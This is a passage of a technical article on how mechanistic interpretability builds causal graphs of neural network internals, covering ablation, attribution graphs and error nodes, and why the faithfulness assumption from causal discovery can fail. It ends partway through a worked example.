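# Causal graphs of neural network internals and the failure of the faithfulness assumption

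## How causal graphs are drawn from a network's internals

In a causal graph of a neural network, each node stands for a part of the network or a concept that researchers believe the network represents, and an arrow from one node to another means that changing the first changes the second. Such graphs are a main product of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks. Researchers make them by overwriting internal values and recording what else changes, or by fitting a statistical model to recorded activity. Most pairs of nodes in a finished graph have no arrow between them, and readers tend to take a missing arrow to mean no influence. This inference relies on faithfulness, an assumption from causal discovery (the study of how to infer causal graphs from data) that trained networks can violate.

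*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the approach to a 2020 research programme by Chris Olah and colleagues, which treated networks as interpretable features connected into "circuits". Researchers then applied the approach to language models, first using large components as the nodes and later, by mid-2024, using candidate concepts extracted from models with billions of parameters.

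### A forward pass as a causal model

A causal graph is based on a structural causal model. The model has external variables, whose values come from outside it, and internal variables, whose values it determines. Each internal variable has a function that computes it from some of the other variables, and the external variables have a probability distribution over their possible values. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function uses it. An intervention, written $do(Z = z')$, replaces the function for $Z$ with the constant $z'$ and leaves all other functions unchanged. $Z$ then no longer depends on its causes, but the variables downstream of $Z$ still depend on it.

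A forward pass, the calculation that turns a prompt into a prediction, fits this definition closely. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat the prompt as the external variables and the activations (the numbers that the network computes along the way) as the internal ones. In an ordinary language model, the prompt and the trained weights determine every activation, so the only randomness is in the choice of prompt. Networks that draw random numbers as they run, such as diffusion models, need extra external variables for the noise.

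A researcher studying a neural network is in an unusual position compared with an epidemiologist or an economist. As McGrath and colleagues point out, every parameter of the causal model is known, and an experimenter can read or overwrite any value. But the model has an enormous number of parameters, and almost none of them has an obvious meaning.

### The compute graph and its parts

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. Each layer adds to that vector:

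$$z_l = z_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $z_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a_l$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $m_l$ is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head copies information from one token position to another, using weights that depend on the text, called its attention pattern. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

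The compute graph represents the network's calculation exactly. A researcher chooses the nodes, such as whole attention heads or single neurons, and the architecture determines the edges. Each node adds its output to the residual stream, which later nodes take as input, so nearly every node has an edge to nearly every later one. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) counted about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small at the level of detail they used, which makes the graph correct but too dense to explain much.

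Researchers therefore publish an extracted graph, a much smaller graph of selected parts or concepts, which they infer from experiments or recordings. Where this graph has no arrow, the network's wiring diagram usually still has a connection, so the diagram cannot confirm that the arrow should be missing. Researchers omit an arrow when they judge that the connection carries nothing important for the task.

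In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show how far such judgements can vary. They gave five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) one simple copying task, changed only how common the tokens in the prompts were, and ran each extraction three times, which produced 75 graphs. The arrows differed between token frequencies and between repeated runs at the same frequency. Yet arrows found at only one frequency generally helped at the others too, and in every model except the smallest, a core of widely shared arrows recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The same computation can thus yield different extracted graphs, and an arrow may be missing from one of them only because the search happened to keep another.

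Heads and MLPs have a further drawback as nodes, which is that one part often does several unrelated jobs. Single neurons do too. Many researchers therefore use the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, give the standard form:

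$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The vector $h$ is the original activation, $z$ holds the feature values, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. There are many more features than entries in $h$. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, while a penalty keeps most features at zero on any given input. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. People often look at the texts that activate a feature and interpret it as a concept, such as "related to sports".

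Barez and colleagues list known defects of learned feature dictionaries, including features that never activate, duplicate features, features that split or absorb one another, and dictionaries that change with the random seed of the training run. The features also don't fully reconstruct the network's activations, and a graph of features has no node for whatever the network does with the remainder.

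### Overwriting a part

The standard example in this literature is indirect object identification, a small grammatical task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The correct continuation of a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by its logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score that a model assigns to a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

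To find out which parts produce that preference, researchers ablate them, which means they remove a part's contribution during a run and see what happens to the score. They have to replace that contribution with something, and there are a few options.

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value for most parts, and later layers may rely on the usual average as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
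- Mean ablation inserts the part's average output over a reference set of prompts. This deletes what varies across the set and preserves what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, one grammatical template at a time, so that the grammar survived and the clue about who was the indirect object did not.
- Resample ablation inserts the value that the part took on another prompt. The inserted value is at least one that the network really produces, but a single substitute can be unrepresentative, so McGrath and colleagues drew theirs from 15 alternative prompts.

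The value substituted for an activation can change the graph. Conmy and colleagues tested their search method on two tiny transformers whose algorithms they knew in advance. The method recovered the circuits perfectly when they replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when they used activations from other inputs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers zero ablation generally unprincipled but makes an exception for units that are normally zero, such as sparse autoencoder features.

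Activation patching is the usual way to do resampling. The experimenter runs the network on a clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant clue, then repeats one of those runs with a single activation replaced by its value from the other, and lets the change carry through the rest of the network. Putting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether that part of the network is necessary for the behaviour, and putting a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

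### Total, direct and indirect effect

A part can influence the output by more than one route, so "the effect" of an ablation needs a definition. Take a toy network with two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, and an output $Y$:

$$B = -2A, \qquad Y = 5A + B$$

Suppose the prompt sets $A$ to 1. Then $B$ is −2 and $Y$ is 3. Now ablate $A$ by setting it to 0.

| Experiment | $A$ | $B$ | $Y$ | Change in $Y$ |
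|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact run | 1 | −2 | 3 | |
| Total effect: ablate $A$, let $B$ respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Direct effect: ablate $A$, hold $B$ at its original value | 0 | −2 | −2 | −5 |
| Indirect effect: keep $A$, give $B$ the value it has when $A$ is ablated | 1 | 0 | 5 | +2 |

In a linear system like this one, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but they need not in real networks, which are nonlinear. Multiplying the coefficients along each route from cause to effect and then adding the products gives the total. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) uses this method in a different three-variable example. Here it gives $5 + (-2)(1) = 3$ units of $Y$ for each unit of $A$. This is smaller than the direct effect of 5, which shows that a total effect can understate a direct one.

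An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The direct effect on the logits is also cheap to estimate, because the final residual stream is a sum: a researcher can take one part's contribution to the sum and convert it into logits on its own, holding the normalisation at the end of the network at its recorded value. Only parts at the last token position can have a direct effect in this sense. Information from any earlier position has to pass through at least one attention head to get there. (The vocabulary is not uniform across papers. Mueller uses "indirect effect" for the result of an ordinary patching experiment, on the view that the patched part is an intermediate step between prompt and output.)

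Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure direct effects. They replaced a head's activation with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes, in this case those that reach the logits without passing through another attention head. The outputs of MLPs on those routes could still change, so the effects were direct only with respect to other heads. Whether an effect counts as direct always depends on which parts of the network the researcher treats as nodes.

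The three heads whose replacement most hurt the correct answer were 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. From the last position in the sentence, these heads attend mainly to "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy the name they attend to. When given a name directly, each head had that name among its five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named them name-mover heads. Working backwards, they found heads that steer the name movers away from "John", and earlier heads that detect that "John" has occurred twice. The full circuit has 26 heads, including backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed. With all other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Interpretability researchers call this agreement between a circuit and the whole model "faithfulness". "Circuit faithfulness"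 is a clearer name, because "faithfulness" has a different meaning in causal discovery.

### From measurements to a graph

Wang and colleagues assembled their graph by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the ablating and pruning with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full compute graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each node, it tests each incoming edge in turn by replacing the edge's value with its value from a corrupted prompt, then measures how much further this moves the pruned network's predictions from those of the intact network. If the additional shift is below a threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On a task in which GPT-2 small must name a year later than a given one, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found manually.

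A missing arrow in such a graph means only that deleting the edge changed the output by less than $\tau$, with this corrupted prompt, after the algorithm had already deleted certain other edges. The order of the deletions can change the result, as it did in one of Conmy and colleagues' own cases. Testing every edge is slow, so many later methods estimate all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how steeply the score responds to a small change in each activation. *CircuitKIT*, a software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, includes thirteen discovery algorithms, most of them gradient-based.

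Attribution graphs instead describe a network's computation on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first trained a substitute for the MLPs, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features predict the MLPs' outputs. For each prompt, they then added correction terms for the substitute's errors and froze the attention patterns and normalisation at their recorded values. This makes the input to each feature a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The weight of an arrow is one term of that sum, the activation of the source feature times the strength of its connection to the target. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

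In one case, the model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has separate routes from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the matching letters, but "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the method cannot represent because it holds attention patterns fixed. They checked arrows by suppressing features in the original model, and the results mostly agreed with the graphs. But they also froze the attention patterns in those checks, so the checks could not have detected influence through changes in attention patterns. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later extended the graphs to cover these changes in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

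Researchers can also fit a graph to recorded activations without intervening on the network. Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, runs the model on many prompts, records the values of the chosen parts, and predicts each part from earlier ones by linear regression with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. Non-zero coefficients become arrows, and the order of the layers fixes their direction. On a benchmark of networks with known circuits, the method matched the accuracy of leading intervention-based methods with a fraction of the computation. Yin and colleagues note that the leftover term in the regression is the error from approximating a nonlinear calculation with a linear one, rather than the independent random noise of textbook regressions, because a network's activations are deterministic. The penalty also removes links that look weak in the fit, whether or not they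 are weak in the network.

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) fitted graphs of 226 to 260 arrows over 64 autoencoder features, all from one layer of GPT-2 Medium. All the features are functions of the same activation vector, so none of them causes another in the compute graph, and the arrows must reflect something else, such as shared causes in earlier layers. The paper reports that intervening on features with many outgoing arrows had over five times the effect of intervening on random ones, but these interventions set features to zero in the fitted equations, not in GPT-2 itself. A feature without outgoing arrows has no effect in those equations by definition, so the comparison favours well-connected features and is weak evidence about what happens inside the model.

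*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) defines two assumptions from causal discovery that are used to read such graphs. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything that is not its effect, given its direct causes. If a dependence remains after accounting for those causes, a reader can therefore infer from an arrow that one part influences the other. Under faithfulness, every independence in the data follows from the shape of the graph, so a reader can infer from a missing arrow that one part has no direct influence on the other.

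## The Markov condition and what a graph of concepts leaves out

The causal Markov condition has an equivalent form that is easier to calculate with. If a graph has no cycles and its variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ satisfy the condition, their joint probability distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid PA(X_i))$$

Here $PA(X_i)$ stands for the parents of $X_i$, the variables with arrows into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* derives the formula by listing the variables in causal order. Any joint distribution can be written as a product in which each variable is conditioned on everything earlier in the list. Under the Markov condition, we can drop every earlier variable except the parents, because the others give no more information about the variable once we know its parents.

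### Chains, forks and colliders

To find out which independences a graph implies, researchers use a rule called d-separation. It builds on three small graphs.

- In a chain, $X \to Z \to Y$, the outer variables are dependent, but become independent given $Z$. If one head detects a repeated name, a second uses that signal to steer attention, and a third copies a name to the output, then the first head tells us nothing more about the third once we know the second (provided that there is no other route).
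- In a fork, $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$, the outer variables are again dependent, and again independent given $Z$. $Z$ could be the language of the prompt, and $X$ and $Y$ two features that respond to French.
- In a collider, $X \to Z \leftarrow Y$, the outer variables are independent, but become dependent given $Z$. Suppose $Z = X + Y$. If we know that $Z$ is 5, then learning that $X$ is 2 tells us that $Y$ is 3. A researcher who keeps only the prompts that a model answers correctly is conditioning on a variable of this kind, and can create correlations between features that were unrelated before.

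Suppose we know the values of a set of variables in a larger graph. A path between two other variables is active if every collider on it is in the set or has a descendant in the set, and no other node on it is in the set. If no path is active, the set d-separates the two variables. The Markov condition guarantees that d-separated variables are independent given the set. Faithfulness is the converse, that variables independent given the set are d-separated by it.

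The chain and the fork imply the same independence, so recordings alone are not enough to distinguish them. But in a neural network, the order of the layers often determines the direction of an arrow.

### Why the full compute graph satisfies the condition

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the forward pass as a recursion. The activations at layer 0 are the input, $a^{(0)} = x$, and each later layer is a function of the one before, $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$. Given the values of its parents, a node has only one possible value and is therefore independent of everything else, so the Markov condition holds at every node. This is true regardless of how training went or what the activations mean. Mazaheri and colleagues state the general result that data from a structural causal model satisfy the condition if the model has no unobserved common causes.

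Words in real text predict one another ("New" is often followed by "York"), so a graph that starts with the prompt's tokens as unconnected nodes would violate the Markov condition. Treating the whole prompt as one starting node solves this.

### What goes wrong when nodes are dropped

The argument above applies to a graph that contains every node, but an extracted graph contains very few of them. Dropping a node is often harmless. If $A \to H \to B$ is a chain, leaving out $H$ gives $A \to B$, which is correct, though less detailed. But if the dropped node influences two or more of the remaining nodes, it is an omitted common cause, and those nodes can be dependent for a reason that the graph doesn't contain.

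Every feature in a language model is a function of the prompt, so any two features can be correlated because they respond to related properties of the text. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, so editing the activations might not change whether the model refuses. Conditioning on the whole prompt doesn't solve this problem, because in an ordinary network it fixes every activation and leaves no variation to study.

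**Bypass paths.** The residual stream carries the output of early layers to all later ones, so information can bypass the nodes the researcher selected in between. Suppose an early layer writes two quantities, $S$ and $T$, to the stream. They are independent across prompts, each has variance 1, and neither is in the graph. A feature $B$ in a middle layer equals $S + T$, and a later feature $C$ reads from the stream. The table gives three possibilities for $C$. The slope is $\mathrm{Cov}(B, C)/\mathrm{Var}(B)$, the coefficient from a linear regression of $C$ on $B$ in recorded activations.

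| How the network computes $C$ | Slope in recordings | Change in $C$ per unit change in $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| $C = 2S$ | 1 | 0 |
| $C = B + 2S$ | 2 | 1 |
| $C = B - 2S$ | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, $B$ has no influence on $C$, but a graph fitted to recordings would have an arrow between them. In the second row, $B$ does influence $C$, but the arrow's weight is twice what it should be.

The features of a sparse autoencoder describe only the approximation $\hat{h}$, while later layers in the real network receive the original activation $h$, which includes the reconstruction error $h - \hat{h}$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews evidence that this error is not random noise, which makes leaving it out more serious. Part of it is linearly predictable, and dictionaries of different sizes repeatedly have high error in the same contexts, which suggests that they systematically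 miss certain things. The review also cites an experiment in which Marks and colleagues severely disrupted the model by deleting the residual stream errors from their circuits. Deleting the errors of attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The error can therefore carry information that the behaviour depends on, and it can carry the same information to several later features at once.

One concept can be split across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, completes with "during". They looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each candidate was active on only some. Larger dictionaries seemed to produce narrower features. A related defect is absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one, leaving the general one to represent something like "U.S. cities except for New York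 and Los Angeles".

Splitting a concept can make a graph violate the Markov condition. Suppose $A$ influences $D$ only through a concept $K$, and the dictionary splits $K$ into $K_1$ and $K_2$. Conditioning on $K_1$ alone doesn't hold the concept fixed. $A$ still helps to predict $D$ because it is informative about $K_2$, so a graph with only $K_1$ needs an arrow from $A$ to $D$ that bypasses the concept. Ameisen and colleagues work around splitting by manually merging related features into "supernodes". In their acronym example, one supernode combines three features that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. They describe the merging as laborious and somewhat subjective, and think it probably loses information.

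*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) tests whether each node's parents screen off everything else, using graphs of concepts from tasks such as disease diagnosis and sentiment analysis. For each node, the test compares predictions from its parents with predictions from every set of concepts that lacks at least one parent. If the graph is right, the parents should predict better. The test can expose a missing parent, but it is poor at detecting false arrows, because a superfluous parent gives the predictor more information and so should rarely make the graph look worse.

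### Extra arrows and missing arrows

Violations of the Markov condition and of faithfulness tend to cause opposite errors. Many discovery algorithms begin with an arrow or line between every pair of variables, and delete it when they find a set of other variables that makes the pair independent. If an omitted common cause links two features, there may be no such set among the recorded variables, and the algorithm keeps a false arrow. If faithfulness fails, for example because the effects along two routes cancel, the algorithm finds an independence that the graph's structure doesn't imply, and deletes a true arrow.

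Statistical mistakes follow the same pattern. As *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* explains, a test adds an arrow when it wrongly detects a dependence and removes one when it misses a real dependence. A graph can therefore have both extra and missing arrows, and more data will fix only the statistical mistakes.

The last row of the table shows an exception to the rule. $B$ influences $C$, but the omitted variable $S$ shifts their correlation by exactly the same amount in the opposite direction, so the regression shows no relationship. This is a failure of faithfulness in the complete graph, which includes $S$. In practice, the researcher doesn't know about $S$ and sees two features that seem unrelated.

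Interventions help a great deal with false arrows. Overwriting $B$ disconnects it from $S$, so $C$ changes only if $B$ influences $C$. Even unlimited recordings don't contain this information. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes this point about scores that rank features by how strongly they are associated with a behaviour. Two response functions can fit all the recordings equally well but predict different effects for an edit that moves the activations in a direction the recordings don't cover. Ablating a higher-scoring feature therefore doesn't necessarily have a larger effect.

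### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs show the missing part more openly than most other methods, by giving it its own nodes. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The sum of these contributions differs somewhat from the true MLP output, so the graph has an error node for the difference at every layer and token position. Error nodes have arrows out but none in. Nobody knows what they mean, but a reader can see how much depends on them.

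Two scores measure this dependence. Both start by taking the absolute value of every arrow's weight and rescaling, so that the arrows into each node sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along routes of all lengths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The completeness score averages, over all nodes, the share of each node's direct incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score measures influence along whole routes to the output. Every route starts at either a prompt token or an error node, because only those nodes have no inputs, and the score is the share of influence on the output that starts at prompt tokens.

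*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and compares several ways of limiting how many features can be active. The paper's own method allows exactly 360 per token and lets the hardest layers use more of them. JumpReLU, the common alternative, gives each feature a threshold and ended up with 452 active features per token. The Qwen scores can be compared only roughly with those for the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, because the Qwen scores are averages over 100 prompts and the others come from one representative prompt.

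| Model and dictionary | Reconstruction error | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoder | 11.5% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 18-layer model, separate transcoder per layer | | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues' method | 27.1% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, JumpReLU | 32.2% | 0.90 | 0.59 |

Even in the best case, almost 40% of the influence on the output traces back to error nodes. The completeness scores are much higher because they count only one step, the direct inputs to each node. If every node received 90% of its input from identified nodes, then over a route of five steps $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ of the influence would trace back to the prompt.

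The same reasoning suggests that separate transcoders do much worse on replacement, but hardly any worse on completeness, because their routes are longer. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found an average route length of 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer version. But shorter routes aren't necessarily the ones the network uses. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate transcoders has a route through seven successive Copenhagen features, and its Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph collapses the Copenhagen features into the first layer, and the reinforcement disappears. If the original model does rely on that reinforcement, the cross-layer graph describes the model's steps less accurately, despite its better score.

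The replacement score also depends on how many features a researcher includes. Of the four methods that Zhuo and colleagues compared, JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. They attribute that score to its larger number of active features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that keeping every MLP neuron as a node gives a replacement score of 1.0, since no error is left for error nodes to represent. But the graph then has far more nodes, and many of them are neurons with several unrelated functions.

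Bigger dictionaries will probably reduce the unexplained variance slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduces it by about 11%. If this trend continued well beyond the sizes they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary roughly 75 times larger.

Graphs for some prompts leave out much more than average. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so it was impossible to trace where the refusal came from.

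Error nodes also don't fully restore the Markov condition. The error at layer 10 has no causes in the graph, although in the real network it depends on layers 1 to 9. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, points out that adding the errors back makes the substitute behave identically to the original model only on the given input. Suppressing an early feature may change the later errors in the real network, but the errors in the graph stay fixed.

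Ameisen and colleagues measured the consequences by making the same small changes in both models. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the mismatch grew considerably over further layers. Fixed errors are only one possible reason, and they suspect that the frozen normalisation caused the mismatch in the size of the responses. The results were more encouraging when they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, and relatively few pairs had little influence in the graph but a large effect in the experiment.

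By default, these graphs also leave out features that are inactive on the prompt, and error nodes don't record this omission. An inactive feature can matter because something switched it off. When Ameisen and colleagues studied why models make up answers, they found that features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing such prompts with ones about an invented "Michael Batkin".

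### A test case: Causal Concept Graphs

Causal Concept Graphs, a method Meherab and colleagues published in March 2026, has no error nodes and relies entirely on recordings. It is a useful test case because the paper gives the equations for every step, so we can check what the arrows and the headline score mean.

The method takes the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium at layer 12 of 24 and averages it over the tokens of a prompt. An autoencoder turns this average into 256 features, of which it keeps the 13 strongest and sets the rest to zero. Meherab and colleagues did this for 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets: ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. For each dataset they selected the 64 features that were active most often, and fitted a linear model:

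$$\min_W \; \|C - CW\|_F^2 + \lambda_1 \|W\|_1 + \lambda_2 h(W)$$

Each row of $C$ holds the feature values for one question, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the arrow from feature $i$ to feature $j$. The first term penalises errors in predicting each feature from the others, the second pushes small weights to zero, and the third penalises cycles. The resulting graphs have 226 arrows for ARC-Challenge, 260 for StrategyQA and 234 for LogiQA.

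The arrows in the graph can't represent computation between the features, because all 64 features come from the same averaged vector and none can influence another. Looking at separate token positions doesn't change this, since what layer 12 writes at one position can reach other positions only in layer 13 and above. The arrows must come from something else, mainly the content and format of the question. Layer order can't settle their direction either, so it depends on the fit and the penalty on cycles.

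An arrow between features of the same layer can instead describe how concepts are organised. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) build graphs in which an arrow runs from a broad feature to a more specific one, without requiring that one cause the other. They list several possible sources of spurious relations, including features that happen to occur together, duplicates, and indirect ancestors that look like direct parents.

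The autoencoder keeps exactly 13 features active on every question, so whenever one feature becomes active, another must become inactive. This makes features statistically dependent even if nothing in GPT-2 connects them. If all 256 were equally common and otherwise unrelated, the correlation between the on/off states of any two would be $-1/255$, which is negligible. But real features are not equally common, and the effect could be much stronger between features that often compete for the last of the 13 places. Any arrows that result from this constraint describe the autoencoder rather than the language model, but it is hard to say how many there are.

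**The fidelity score.** Meherab and colleagues call their comparison of well-connected and random features the Causal Fidelity Score. The effect of feature $i$ is the average change in its children when $c_i$ becomes zero, where the children are the features with $W_{ij} > 0.01$. The formula takes this change from the product $CW$. Setting $c_i$ to zero changes the predicted value of child $j$ on question $n$ by exactly $c_{ni} W_{ij}$, so the effect simplifies to

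$$\Delta_i = \Big(\sum_n c_{ni}\Big) \times \big(\text{average weight of the arrows from } i \text{ to its children}\big)$$

This is a property of the fitted weights and the recorded activity, so it would be the same however GPT-2 responded to a real ablation.

The score then pairs 20 well-connected features with 20 random ones, divides each well-connected feature's effect by its random partner's, and averages the ratios. Any divisor below 0.001 counts as 0.001, and any ratio above 10 counts as 10. The average was 5.65 for features chosen using the graph, 3.38 for features chosen by how much they vary, 2.48 for features chosen by their activity, and 1.03 for features chosen at random.

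A random feature without children has an effect of zero, so a pair that includes one usually scores the maximum of 10. According to the paper's appendix, most randomly drawn features have no children. If 52% of the pairs scored 10 for this reason, and the well-connected features had no advantage in the other 48%, the average would still be about 5.7. Meherab and colleagues argue that the cap makes their result a conservative lower bound. This seems wrong for pairs with a childless feature, because they have no meaningful ratio for the cap to reduce.

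The random baseline is also puzzling. If half of all features had no children, only the second feature would be childless in a quarter of random pairs. Those pairs alone would normally bring the baseline to 2.5. Either fewer features are childless than the appendix suggests, or the baseline comes from a different calculation.

The p-values (below 0.0001) show only that the difference recurs across 15 runs, five random seeds on each of three datasets. A difference that follows from the formula would recur as well. The evaluation also uses the same 300 questions as the fitting.

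The graphs summarize which features vary together on a certain kind of question, after adjusting linearly for the other features. Meherab and colleagues report that the graphs are stable across seeds and differ between datasets, with a few hubs in StrategyQA and longer chains in LogiQA. They interpret the chains as a sign of sequential deduction. One reason to doubt this is that their word counts for the LogiQA prompts are close to zero, because the passages are stored in separate fields. If GPT-2 was given only the text they counted, it had almost nothing to reason about. Researchers could still use the graphs to choose which features to ablate in GPT-2 itself, and measure the effect on later layers or the answer.

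Meherab and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their model is linear, but transformers are nonlinear. They tested only one network and used a single layer, although reasoning probably spans many. A bug invalidated their check on whether the autoencoder's features overlap. They compared their method with simplified versions of two others, and the one they call "ROME-style" omits the corrupted runs that the original ROME uses to trace effects. They also suggest a cleaner score that would draw random features only from those with children in the graph. They name over-interpretation as the main risk and advise treating the graphs as partial evidence.

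## The faithfulness condition and the ways it can fail

The Markov condition alone never justifies leaving out an arrow. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it is compatible with any data. To infer a missing arrow from an independence, we need faithfulness, which Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, describe as the converse of the Markov condition. When both conditions hold, the independences in the data are exactly the d-separations in the graph.

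Circuit faithfulness, the agreement between a circuit and the whole model, is a different property. Interpretability researchers also use the word in other ways. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses "causal faithfulness" for a property of attributions, which are scores for how much each token or concept contributed to an output. Its central requirement is that the scores predict the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it:

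$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the output logit, $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the change that the scores predict, and $\xi$ is a tolerance. Researchers can measure circuit faithfulness and this kind of agreement by running the model. Faithfulness in causal discovery relates the data to the true graph. Researchers usually don't have that graph, so they have to assume faithfulness.

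### Birth control pills and thrombosis

Philosophers often illustrate a failure of faithfulness with a case that Hesslow published in 1976. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis (a blood clot) through a chemical in the blood, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. The numbers below are invented so that the two effects cancel out.

| | Chance of pregnancy | Thrombosis per 10,000, not pregnant | Thrombosis per 10,000, pregnant | Thrombosis per 10,000, overall |
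|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pill | 40% | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Pill | 0% | 3 | | 3 |

Thrombosis is equally common among women who take the pill and women who don't, but among women who aren't pregnant, those on the pill have three times the risk. A randomised trial would also find no overall effect, because the women assigned to the pill would have more of the clotting chemical but fewer pregnancies, and the two effects would cancel. *When Dependence Disappears* notes that the routes cancel only if their strengths match exactly, and philosophers dispute how often that happens in real systems.

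Zhang and Spirtes draw an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ if, for some fixed setting of every other variable, changing $X$ changes the probability of $Y$. By this test, the graph should have an arrow from the pill to thrombosis, because the pill makes a difference when pregnancy is held fixed, even though its total effect is zero. A survey or trial that measures only the pill and thrombosis would not reveal this arrow.

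### A worked example

We can follow a discovery algorithm step by step in a linear model with the same structure. Let $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$ be independent noise terms with variance 1. In a language model, they would stand for whatever else in the prompts makes each part vary.

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad X_2 = 2X_1 + N_2, \qquad X_3 = X_1 - 0.5X_2 + N_3$$

The direct effect of $X_1$ on $X_3$ is 1. The effect through $X_2$ is $2 \times (-0.5) = -1$, so the total effect is 0. Substituting the second equation into the third shows that $X_1$ drops out completely:

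$$X_3 = X_1 - 0.5(2X_1 + N_2) + N_3 = -0.5N_2 + N_3$$

*Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) gives the covariances of this family of models for any coefficients. With the coefficients above, the correlations are as follows.

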